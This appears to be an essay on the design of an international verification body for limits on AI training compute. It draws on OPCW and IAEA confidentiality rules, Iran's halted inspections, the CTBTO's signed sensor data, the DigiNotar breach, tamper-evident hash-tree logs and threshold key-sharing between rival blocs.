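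The OPCW was then checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent that had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and was about to examine a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* describes a wider campaign, with remote attempts to break into the OPCW's computers in April and emails to its staff in May that impersonated the Swiss authorities. The campaign also extended to an outside contractor, as the four officers planned to travel to Spiez in Switzerland, home of a laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW.

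The host country's intelligence service stopped the wi-fi attack, but an inspectorate can't count on that every time. It can, however, limit what a successful intruder finds. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the chemical weapons treaty, requires the OPCW to collect only the minimum data it needs. Staff must, as far as possible, store files in a form that hides which facility they describe, and they may see only what their work requires. Inspectors may not record anything they come across by accident that is unrelated to compliance.

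The OPCW (2019) sorts confidential information by how much harm its disclosure would do. The last column of the table lists possible examples of each class under an AI treaty.

| Class | Effect of disclosure | Examples from the OPCW | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to a state, a company or the treaty | General reports on verification, routine correspondence | Total number of chips in each country |
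| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans, agreements with facilities | Inspection reports, seal numbers |
| Highly protected | Serious damage, including to national security | Samples, site plans, customer lists | Floor plans, training code, model weights |

A state's declarations can go into any of these classes, depending on how sensitive the state considers them. Much of the most sensitive material never enters the OPCW's files, because the inspected plant can keep it locked up on site and show it to inspectors only during a visit. The plant could alter the papers between visits, but if the records were digital, an inspectorate that held a hash of them would notice the change. An AI verification body could therefore leave even more at the site than the OPCW does.

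Keeping less information at headquarters doesn't help if copies go to all the other member states. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to give member states the declarations they need to satisfy themselves that the others are complying. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) describes an encrypted alternative to the diplomatic pouch. By April 2026, 69 states had registered, and 42 of the 72 annual declarations received by then for 2025 had come through the system. The OPCW also uses it to send redacted declarations to 35 states twice a year. The system speeds up inspections, but one break-in could now expose documents that used to travel separately. A safer system for A and B would automatically send a hash of each declaration and show the full text only to named officials in a reading room.

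### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its obligation to account for nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in, hitting enrichment plants that Iran had declared to the IAEA. Iranian officials accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of issuing a politicised report that gave the attackers a pretext. They also accused the agency of leaking secrets to Israel, which nobody outside Iran has confirmed. In July 2025 an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency and made inspections subject to approval by the Supreme National Security Council.

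The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. That June, IAEA chief Grossi said that an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran gave inspectors access, just after Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that no access was planned, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes the spokesman for Iran's negotiators denying any new commitments. In October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

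Iran restated its position the following month. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Tehran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was openly threatening its nuclear sites, but promised to resume them once conditions allowed. Tehran also worried about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep its data confidential. Iran's ambassador told the Board that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran's mission in Vienna had earlier accused Grossi of a double standard in his response to attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear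 facilities* (2026).

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that inspectors were ready and no technical obstacle remained. The IAEA last put Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not verified it since the June 2025 strikes. The only site they have visited since then is the Bushehr power plant, whose fuel is far below weapons grade. They don't know exactly where one new enrichment plant is, because the bombing began on the day they were due to see it.

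The IAEA has the stronger legal case, since Iran is still bound by a treaty that requires inspections. Iran's fear of another attack is also reasonable, because a country with a seat on the IAEA's Board bombed sites that Iran had declared to the agency. A country might keep inspectors out because it fears another attack or because it wants to hide uranium, so outsiders can't tell Iran's motive from its refusal.

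Better secrecy would solve only part of this. The IAEA's rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, already require it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Staff may share confidential information only with the director-general and with colleagues he has authorised because their safeguards duties require it. The agency marks safeguards information by sensitivity and restricts access accordingly. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA can give the Board specific information about a country only to the extent that the Board needs it, and can publish summaries of nuclear material only if the states concerned agree.

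These promises matter to companies too. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, considers the IAEA's duty of secrecy when a firm asks it to withhold sensitive information. Without such assurances, states may not agree to inspections at all. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons out of concern for proprietary information.

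But the rules mainly bind the IAEA's staff, and information also leaks from governments. The Associated Press quoted the agency's confidential November report on the day member states received it. Nobody has said who showed it to the reporters, but once a report goes to dozens of capitals, its secrecy depends on the least careful of them. An inspectorate should write every report to its board assuming that newspapers will print it, and should leave out site plans and staff names.

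Krawec suggests that AI developers could submit lists of their hardware privately to a central authority, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA. That would protect commercial secrets, but it wouldn't reassure a government that feared its declared sites would be bombed. The parties could promise not to attack any declared data centre. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement about nuclear sites and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Satellites can already see a site with 100,000 chips, so declaring a large data centre gives away less than declaring a hidden enrichment plant.

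The agreement should also cover interruptions to inspections. Inspectors who return to Iran can at least weigh whatever uranium they find, but nobody can measure what a data centre's chips computed last year. At the rates in the running example, the 17 months between the first strikes and the November 2026 Board meeting would allow 18 forbidden training runs. If A sincerely believed that inspections had become dangerous, it could switch the chips off until inspections resumed, and B could check from outside for waste heat and power use. The agreement should treat refusing both inspection and shutdown as a breach.

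### A treaty organisation or a private non-profit?

The IAEA and the OPCW are treaty organisations, so governments protect them by agreement. Each has an agreement with its host country (Austria for the IAEA, the Netherlands for the OPCW), and other member states also owe it certain immunities. A private non-profit such as ICANN or AFRINIC must obey local law like any other company.

| Event | Treaty organisation | Private non-profit |
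|---|---|---|
| A customer sues | Local courts normally have to dismiss the case | A court can order it to act or stop |
| A creditor tries to freeze its money | Its funds are immune | A judge can freeze them, as AFRINIC found |
| Police arrive with a search warrant | They need the head's consent to enter | It has to let them in |
| The host imposes sanctions on a member | The host's orders don't bind it, but its bank may refuse payments | It has to comply or get a licence, as ICANN does |
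| An employee leaks secrets | Local courts can try the employee only if the head waives immunity | Local courts can try the employee |

The treaty form is clearly better for a body that holds evidence about rival states. Its main disadvantage is that governments have to negotiate and ratify the treaty, which may take years. The International Committee of the Red Cross has an intermediate form. It is a private association under Swiss law, but an agreement with Switzerland gives it immunities much like those of a treaty organisation. A and B could start with something similar, although an agreement with one host country doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

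Immunity also depends on how the host country's courts interpret it. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that, under an American statute, international organisations get only as much immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. A and B should therefore write the protections into the treaty itself and state that they cover keys, backups and equipment in transit.

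People harmed by an organisation with legal immunity still need somewhere to complain. Under the OPCW's annex, the organisation is not liable if its staff leak secrets. The director-general can discipline the culprit and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. These measures would help little if an AI company lost a model worth billions of dollars, and no inspectorate could afford to compensate it. This is another reason not to let the inspectorate hold the model.

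The choice of host country matters even with full immunity. OPCW (2018) describes the Netherlands as responsible for protecting its headquarters, and Dutch intelligence did protect it that year. But a service that can spot a foreign team targeting the building is also well placed to spy on it. Russia has reason to worry about this, because the Netherlands belongs to NATO. A and B should choose a host that is allied with neither of them and has a competent security service. They should also keep the right to jointly search the headquarters for listening devices.

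### Votes, appointments and money

The OPCW's two votes on Bustani show how abstentions can decide whether an inspectorate's head is dismissed. Dismissal should require the votes of two-thirds of all members, so that states that stay out of the dispute help the head remain in office. For inspections, abstentions should instead help the accuser. When one state demands a challenge inspection of another, the chemical weapons treaty lets it go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote to stop it. That takes 31 of 41 votes, so the accuser needs only 11 members to abstain or stay away. If the accuser had to win a majority, the suspect's allies could protect it by abstaining.

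A separate rule should govern orders to stop work. The IAEA's older safeguards rules forbid the agency from asking a state to halt a major nuclear facility unless its Board explicitly decides to. Staff who held a permission key for AI chips would need the same restriction.

The IAEA's Board chooses the agency's director-general by a two-thirds majority, and the General Conference, where every member state has a vote, then approves the choice. A candidate needs 24 of the Board's 35 votes, so the 13 countries with guaranteed seats could block anyone if they acted together. An AI body that reserved seats for the leading AI powers in the same way would give them a similar veto.

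The choice of director-general matters because that person also appoints many of the senior staff and oversees the recruitment of inspectors, as Wasil and colleagues explain. Member states could grant or refuse Bustani a second term as a reward. A single term of six or seven years would remove the temptation to please member states to win reappointment. A deadlock over the next head would do less harm if the treaty specified who would serve as acting head.

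A large contributor can also pressure an inspectorate by refusing to pay. Suppose a body for A and B costs $30 million a year, and each of them pays 40 per cent. If A stops paying, the body loses $12 million a year. A reserve of $24 million would cover that loss for two years, and would equal less than 1 per cent of the cost of the chips in A's data centre. A and B should pay into the reserve before inspections begin, while both still want the agreement. The treaty could also suspend the vote of a state that falls far behind on its payments, as the UN Charter does, although a government that wants to wreck the body may not care about its vote.

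Alternatively, a levy of $7.50 on each of 4 million chips would raise the whole $30 million. But the manufacturer would have to collect it, and if the manufacturer is in A, A's government could order it to stop.

### Who would work there?

Leklem and Maheshwari report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control bodies usually recruit people with few private employers to choose from, but AI companies would want to hire a good AI inspector.

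Most of the work doesn't need highly paid specialists, since technicians on ordinary salaries can count chips, check seals and replace cameras. But a small group would have to judge whether a training log is genuine or whether a mismatch was an accident, and they would be easy to fool if they knew less than the engineers they were inspecting. Twenty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, a third of the budget in the example, which is expensive but not absurd given what they would be checking.

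It is cheaper to borrow engineers from companies or governments that keep paying their salaries. UNSCOM did this, and the UN panel rightly advised against it. If the inspectorate has to borrow people, it should use them to design tests and train staff, and keep them away from the other side's sites and raw data.

The OPCW limits its employees to seven years of service. The rule brings in people with recent experience and makes it harder for anyone to build a personal power base, but Leklem and Maheshwari say it causes a brain drain. If inspectors are spread evenly over the seven years, about 14% have to leave each year, however good they are. An AI body could keep the limit for managers, who have more power to abuse, and let specialists renew their contracts. A panel that excludes A and B should decide on renewals, because otherwise either side could punish an inspector for an unwelcome finding.

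Inspectors who expect to work for an AI company may go easy on it. Those who came from one may still own its shares, which could rise if they found a violation at a competitor. An inspectorate can easily require recruits to sell their shares, but barring them from inspecting a former employer and all its competitors is much harder. Only a few companies train the largest models, so the rule would exclude most qualified candidates. A more practical rule would bar them from inspecting only their former employer and require a colleague with no ties to the industry to sign every finding.

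Departing inspectors also take secrets with them. The OPCW's staff must sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, but a new employer can benefit from what they know without seeing a document. A paid break of two years before inspectors join an AI company would help, because AI changes so fast that much of their technical knowledge would be out of date by then. At the top of the present pay scale, the break would cost $260,000 per person.

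The American reward for information about Iran is $20 million, more than 150 years of an inspector's pay, and no salary could compete with an offer like that. The OPCW has to give a state 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. This gives the state time to look for debts or foreign connections and raise an objection. The state can also refuse a site inspector outright. Iran used a similar right in 2023 to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. A and B should therefore have a limited number of refusals each year, and the inspectorate should keep enough trained substitutes to replace everyone they turn away.

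## Can records and keys be shared so that no single holder need be trusted?

Good hiring rules make it less likely that a rival will bribe an inspectorate's staff. A treaty can also limit what a bribed official could do by spreading the records and keys among many holders. Records are fairly easy to spread, because A, B and any number of other countries can each keep a copy, but keys are harder, because every copy of a key gives a thief another chance to steal it.

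### A log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed

Suppose the third-party custodian in the running example logs the result of every inspection, and B fears that it will later change an entry to protect A. B could keep a full copy of the log and compare the two line by line. With an append-only log, B can make the same check with a few hashes, without seeing the other entries. The usual design is a hash tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes one for a public log of website certificates.

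Take a log with four entries. The custodian hashes each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes these in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

- Left = H(h₁, h₂)
- Right = H(h₃, h₄)
- Top = H(Left, Right)

Changing any entry changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, then the top hash. The custodian signs the top hash and sends it to A and B.

Now suppose that entry 4 records a broken seal in A's data centre, and that B has a copy of the entry. To prove that the log contains it, the custodian sends B two hashes, h₃ and Left. B does the rest:

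1. B hashes its own copy of entry 4 to get h₄.
2. B hashes h₃ and h₄ together to get Right.
3. B hashes Left and Right together and compares the result with the signed top hash.

If the two match, the log contains exactly the entry that B has. The custodian has no practical way to invent values of h₃ and Left that force a match. This is called an inclusion proof. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size, so for a log of a million entries it needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

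The custodian can also prove that it has only added entries. When the log grows from four entries to seven, the old top hash covers the left half of the new tree. The custodian sends B one hash that covers the three new entries, and B combines it with the old top hash. If the result matches the new top hash, the first four entries are unchanged.

A dishonest custodian could get around both checks by keeping two logs and showing one to A and the other to B. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't rule this out. The remedy is to appoint witnesses, independent organisations that each remember the last top hash they saw. A witness asks for proof that the new log extends the old one, and countersigns the new top hash only if the proof is sound. Anyone relying on the log ignores a top hash that too few witnesses have signed.

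If four of five witnesses must sign, any two groups of four have at least three members in common, so the custodian would need three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting logs accepted. If only three had to sign, one dishonest witness could be enough. But requiring four signatures means the log stops when two witnesses are offline.

A and B should also be witnesses, and they can compare top hashes with each other every day. But neither's signature should be compulsory. If it were, A could freeze the log by refusing to sign just before the custodian entered something incriminating.

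### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs statements linking a website's name to its public key. Browsers trusted it to vouch for any website. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs an intrusion into DigiNotar's systems.

The intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network with the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed the trouble was over. But it had missed one for Google's websites, which someone posted publicly on 28 August. By then, attackers had been using it for weeks to impersonate Google to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The attackers may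 have read these users' traffic and taken their passwords.

DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module (HSM) in a well-protected room. Staff had activated keys with smart cards and apparently left them active, so the intruder could use a hacked server to make the HSM sign without stealing the keys. DigiNotar had almost no record of when anyone had used the cards.

DigiNotar also kept its logs on the servers that the intruder had taken over, and the intruder had altered them. The investigators found 531 false certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more, since the intruder could have deleted log entries. Software makers therefore had to reject every certificate that DigiNotar had issued, including genuine ones used by the Dutch government. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that this effectively shut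 down DigiNotar's certificate business.

If a verification body kept its only log beside its signing key, one break-in would cast doubt on years of honest inspection reports. If outside witnesses had countersigned the log every day, the parties could still trust the reports from before the break-in and re-examine only the later ones.

### Logging before trusting

Certificate Transparency, the public logging system that followed, makes false certificates easier to discover. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Browsers can refuse a certificate without timestamps, and website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Under this system, the false Google certificate would have needed a timestamp before a browser accepted it, and Google could have found it in the log.

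The logs don't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if somebody reads them. That is a weakness for a small website whose owner has never heard of the logs. It would matter less in a treaty between A and B, because each would have staff looking for the other's false entries.

Engineers are now designing certificates that are valid only if they have been logged. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft internet standard, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) propose that a certificate authority first add a certificate's contents to its own log. Outside organisations then check and countersign the log, and the finished certificate includes their signatures and an inclusion proof. One motive is to save space, because a common quantum-resistant signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a current one. The design also prevents anyone who steals the authority's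 key from producing such a certificate without leaving a public trace.

An AI treaty could apply the same rule to inspection findings, so that a finding counts only after witnesses have countersigned the log containing it. It should not apply the rule to chip licences. If a chip needs the witnesses' signatures to keep running, they can switch it off by withholding them, and the treaty will have accidentally made them holders of a permission key. Instead, the custodian can log licences after issuing them.

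### A copy from anyone

The internet's root zone shows how a record can be shared without trusting its distributors. Verisign includes a signed hash in the zone, in a record called ZONEMD, which resolvers can use to check their own copies. According to APNIC's *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025), a resolver that also checks the zone's date could fetch its copy from an ordinary commercial content network.

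The date matters because an old copy also passes the hash check. If A handed over last year's chip register, every signature on it would be genuine, but the 50,000 chips A had bought since would be missing. A treaty should therefore require a new signed edition at fixed times, even when nothing has changed, so that everyone knows which edition is the latest.

ZONEMD also leaves users dependent on PTI and Verisign, because a false entry they put in the zone would pass the check in every copy.

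### How rivals share data on nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, gathers evidence that many rival states share. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* provides for 321 monitoring stations, of which 170 detect vibrations in the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect low-frequency sound in the air and 80 sample the air for radioactive material.

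The countries responsible for the monitoring stations own and operate them, but the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires the organisation to give every member equal access to all the data, both raw and processed. The organisation's analysts list and screen suspicious events, and the protocol leaves the final judgement to the member states. A country that distrusts the analysts can therefore analyse the same recordings itself.

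Anyone relying on a station's recordings has to know that the host country didn't alter them. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), Sandia National Laboratories recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations. A simpler method uses one secret key that the sender and receiver share. But as Mukhortova explains in a comparison for test-ban inspections, that key both produces and checks the authentication code. Every country able to check a station's data could therefore forge it. With public-key signatures, they can all check the data, but only the station can sign it.

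Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how such a network sets up its keys. They don't name the organisation, but it closely resembles the CTBTO, and SC Magazine's *Scott Crawford* identifies Crawford as the CTBTO's first information security officer. The process has four steps:

1. A team at the station watches the equipment generate its key pair.
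2. The team sends the public key to a central office in messages that its members have signed.
3. At least m of n operators at the office check the signatures and approve the key, and the office issues a certificate for it.
4. The station signs its data as close to the sensor as possible, and anyone with the certificate can check the signatures.

The designers considered threshold cryptography for the third step. They rejected it because researchers had found ways for a small group to forge signatures in some existing schemes, and because no practical scheme worked with the signature method many governments preferred. They settled for an office procedure in which several operators must approve each request. This is weaker because someone who took control of the certificate-issuing computer could bypass the operators. Practical threshold schemes now exist for standard signature methods, so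 a new verification body could avoid this weakness.

Crawford and Chadwick concluded that distributed trust means "first and foremost, distribution among people". Staff who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the extra effort, while those who didn't understand it tended to think the effort excessive. A verification body should expect the same reactions, and staff who see a safeguard as pointless will look for ways around it.

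The network still uses signing. In April 2026 the CTBTO scheduled training for station operators in generating keys and installing certificates. But the network has taken decades to build. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the last station the United States had promised, in Antarctica, was certified on 5 October 2026, thirty years after the treaty.

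### When the Russian stations went silent

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. Two days later the two closest Russian air-sampling stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data to the CTBTO in Vienna. Russian officials told the CTBTO that they had "communication and network issues", according to Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast*. Stations at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped transmitting on 13 August, The Moscow Times (2019) reported, and one at Peleduy also stopped.

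Bushuev and Lasica (2019) write in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that Russia's defence ministry ran the stations with CTBTO funding. Russia's deputy foreign minister called sharing data "completely voluntary". He had a legal argument, because the treaty has never entered into force and the network runs provisionally.

The experts Bushuev and Lasica interviewed believed that Russia had switched off the connections deliberately. If each of the seven Russian air-sampling stations were out of service 5 per cent of the time, independently, the chance of at least four being out at once would be about one in 5,000. But stations that share a national network can fail together, and Bilibino was far outside the area where the CTBTO's simulation placed the radioactive plume. The outages at Dubna and Kirov are harder to attribute to a fault, and a deliberate shutdown seems more likely.

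Russia may not have been hiding a breach of the treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that the explosion was not a nuclear test, and many analysts thought it involved a secret nuclear-powered missile. An AI agreement would face a similar problem, because data centres also hold secrets unrelated to the training limit. If State A cuts off a monitoring device, State B can't tell whether A is training a forbidden model or hiding a permitted military one.

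RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuels Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* reported that by 20 August the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and sending the missing data. Late data are better than none, and Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* had recommended that stations keep recent recordings for a time. But the host physically controls the station, and a long gap gives the host time to tamper with the equipment.

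Each monitoring device could make late data more reliable by sending a 32-byte hash of its latest recordings every hour over a separate satellite link. If the main connection failed and the full recordings arrived a week later, anyone could check them against the hashes. If the hashes stopped too, a network fault would be a much less convincing explanation.

Crawford and Chadwick's system treats missing data as an alarm, but there also needs to be a deadline for responding. At the rates in the running example, A's 100,000 chips would complete about a quarter of a forbidden training run during a one-week blackout. A could save its progress and continue during the next blackout, so the agreement should limit the total hours lost in a year as well as the length of each gap. Once A reaches a limit, it should have to admit inspectors or switch off the chips, just like a country that interrupts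 inspections.

### Where shared records fall short

Copies and witnesses prevent A from changing a record later, but they don't make the record true. If A declares 97,500 chips when it has 100,000, the log will preserve the false number, and every honest witness will countersign it. Signing data at the sensor doesn't solve this, because A could expose a working sensor to staged conditions.

The best protection is evidence from sources that A doesn't control. RFE/RL reports that monitors in Norway detected a small rise in radioactive iodine after the Nyonoksa explosion, although Norway didn't link the two. For chips, outsiders can compare A's declaration with the manufacturers' sales records and the electricity its data centres use. A couldn't easily rig either comparison, but neither is precise enough to settle every dispute.

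Sharing everything also works for the test-ban organisation partly because earthquakes aren't secret. If twelve countries each held a readable copy of a training log, and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 11 per cent, and a leak couldn't be undone. A and B should therefore share the hashes widely and keep the readable logs at home. Baker and colleagues go further, suggesting that large customers of AI companies could keep their own records of the data processed for them and submit these when the verifier asks, so that no single archive would contain everything.

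The custodian should also add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise the proof for entry 4, which includes the hash of entry 3, could let B guess a short entry such as "pass" or "fail".

### Dividing a key between two blocs

A government can pressure several key holders at once, so A and B should set a key's threshold by counting blocs rather than individuals.

Suppose A and its allies hold *a* shares of a key, B and its allies hold another *a*, and neutral holders have *t*. Any *m* shares are enough to use the key. Each bloc might secretly control up to *c* of the neutral holders, through bribes, threats or a poor choice of neutrals.

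A's bloc can then gather at most *a* + *c* shares. To stop it from using the key alone, the threshold must be higher than that:

*m* ≥ *a* + *c* + 1

A's bloc can also refuse to take part, along with the neutrals it controls. That leaves *a* + *t* − *c* shares in other hands. To stop A's bloc from blocking the key, those shares must be enough:

*m* ≤ *a* + *t* − *c*

Both conditions can be true only if *a* + *c* + 1 is no greater than *a* + *t* − *c*, which simplifies to:

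*t* ≥ 2*c* + 1

The same reasoning applies to B. The table shows what this means when each bloc holds three shares.

| Neutral shares (*t*) | Neutrals a bloc might control (*c*) | Lowest safe *m* | Highest safe *m* | Workable scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | None |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 of 11 |

A three-of-seven rule, like the one for the root key's crypto officers, fails if each bloc holds three of the seven shares, because either bloc can use the key alone. A four-of-seven rule works only while the single neutral holder stays neutral. If one bloc captures that holder, it has four shares and the other has three, so it can use the key and prevent the other from using it.

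A five-of-nine threshold still works if A captures one of the three neutrals. A would then control only four shares, its own three and the captured one, while B and the two remaining neutrals would still hold the five needed.

The number of shares in each bloc cancels out of the final condition, so giving both blocs more shares does not reduce the number of neutrals they need, but it does limit the neutrals' power. If each bloc held one share, with three neutrals and a threshold of three, the neutrals could use the key without either bloc. In the five-of-nine scheme, the neutrals cannot do this, and A and B can use the key together even if all three neutrals refuse.

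Real schemes need spare capacity for absences and spies. If one extra holder might be ill or unable to travel, A and B need a fourth neutral, which makes the scheme five of ten. If A and B might each control one of the other's holders as well as one neutral, they need five neutrals and a threshold of six of eleven.

### Who counts as neutral?

The formula depends on *c*, which nobody can calculate. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* that such systems are secure only if a subset of the parties is honest. The danger for A and B is that one event could compromise several neutrals at once. If two of the three work in a country that relies on A for its defence, A could pressure both into giving up their shares. It would then have five, enough to defeat the five-of-nine scheme. The same could happen if two neutrals kept their shares in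 HSMs from the same manufacturer and A could force that manufacturer to help.

A and B should therefore count neutrals separately only if no one could capture them through the same person or company. Three officials who answer to one minister count as one neutral, as do three companies that keep their shares with the same cloud provider.

Thresholds reduce how much A and B must trust neutral holders, but they don't remove the need for trust. With one neutral holder, both must trust that holder completely. With three, B only has to believe that A controls no more than one of them, and it doesn't need to know which. With no neutral holders, even better cryptography can't avoid a choice between a threshold low enough for either bloc to use the key alone and one high enough for either to prevent its use.

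The key must also be shared from the moment it is created. If one computer generates the whole key and then divides it, whoever controls that computer could keep a copy and bypass the threshold. Crawford and Chadwick cite research on early schemes in which one malicious participant could discover the entire key during its creation. A, B and the neutrals should generate their shares jointly, each on equipment they have checked themselves, using a method that experts from both sides have tried to break.

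### When should either side have a veto?

A and B can do without neutral key holders when it is acceptable for either side to block an action or for either to take it alone. Which rule is better depends on the harm each could cause.

| Action | Risk if one side can act alone | Risk if one side can block | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an accusation to the log | A false accusation, which the other side can answer | The log omits a real violation | Either side alone |
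| Sign an inspection finding | Forgery | A guilty state suppresses the finding | Separate signatures from each side and the neutrals |
| Open a secret record | Espionage, which nobody can undo | The record stays closed | Both sides together |
| Renew chip licences | A state keeps its chips running after breaking the agreement | A state shuts down its rival's data centre | A threshold that includes neutrals |

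Findings need separate signatures because many joint signatures don't show who took part, which would hide A's refusal to sign.

A mutual veto suits secret records because doing nothing keeps them secret. A could refuse to open a log that would prove its guilt, so the agreement has to treat A's refusal as a failed check. B could also refuse to open a log that would prove A's innocence, but the public hashes make this much less dangerous, because A can show its original to the neutral inspectors, who can compare it with the hash in the shared log.

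In case a key holder falls ill, each side can divide its half of the decryption key among three of its own people, any two of whom can use it. Opening a record then takes four people, two from each side. An ordinary threshold scheme with nine holders, three from each side and three neutral, would need seven people to guarantee that both sides had agreed.

Licences issued with a permission key expire, so if renewing them requires A's consent, A can shut down B's data centre by doing nothing. If both countries' licences depend on the same renewal, A's own declared chips will stop too. That might deter A, unless it has secret chips that need no licence. With 20,000 of them, A could finish a forbidden training run in about 145 days while every declared chip in both countries stood idle.

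Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This advice is easy to apply backwards with expiring licences, because the enforcement action is a refusal to sign a renewal. If all nine holders must approve a renewal, any one of them can cause a shutdown, whereas if only five must approve it, a shutdown takes five refusals.

Chips could instead run until they receive a stop order signed by five of the nine holders. Nobody could then shut down a data centre by doing nothing, but A could block a stop order by unplugging the cable that delivers it. Expiring licences avoid this problem, which is the main reason to accept their risks. If A and B can't agree on enough neutral holders, they would do better without a joint permission key, letting each country license its own chips while the verifier watches.

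## How would the proposed AI verification bodies handle records and keys?

The United States and China are the two countries most likely to need a custodian that rivals can share, but so far they have agreed only to talk and to warn each other. The talks were a main result of President Trump's May 2026 meeting with President Xi in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. The leaders met again in Washington in September but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The governments did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

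On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described his expectations for the US-China talks, which the Trump administration calls a dialogue on "superintelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would share methods of testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

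It is unclear whether the next round took place on time. The White House had promised it by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence' dialogue* (2026), and Bessent linked it to a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Brookings' notice for a 23 November online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), describes the dialogue as moving forward but doesn't say whether officials had met.

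The channel lets one government warn the other, but it gives the receiving government no evidence to check. The sender could easily improve this by attaching a hash of its incident log to every alert. If it later shared the log, the receiver could confirm that nobody had changed it since the alert. This needs no verification body, and it would give both governments some practice exchanging evidence.

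### An AI organisation in Shanghai

China has also founded an international AI body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's report on the signing ceremony (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia. Eight more countries soon joined, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The United States is not on the list, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy was among the founders.

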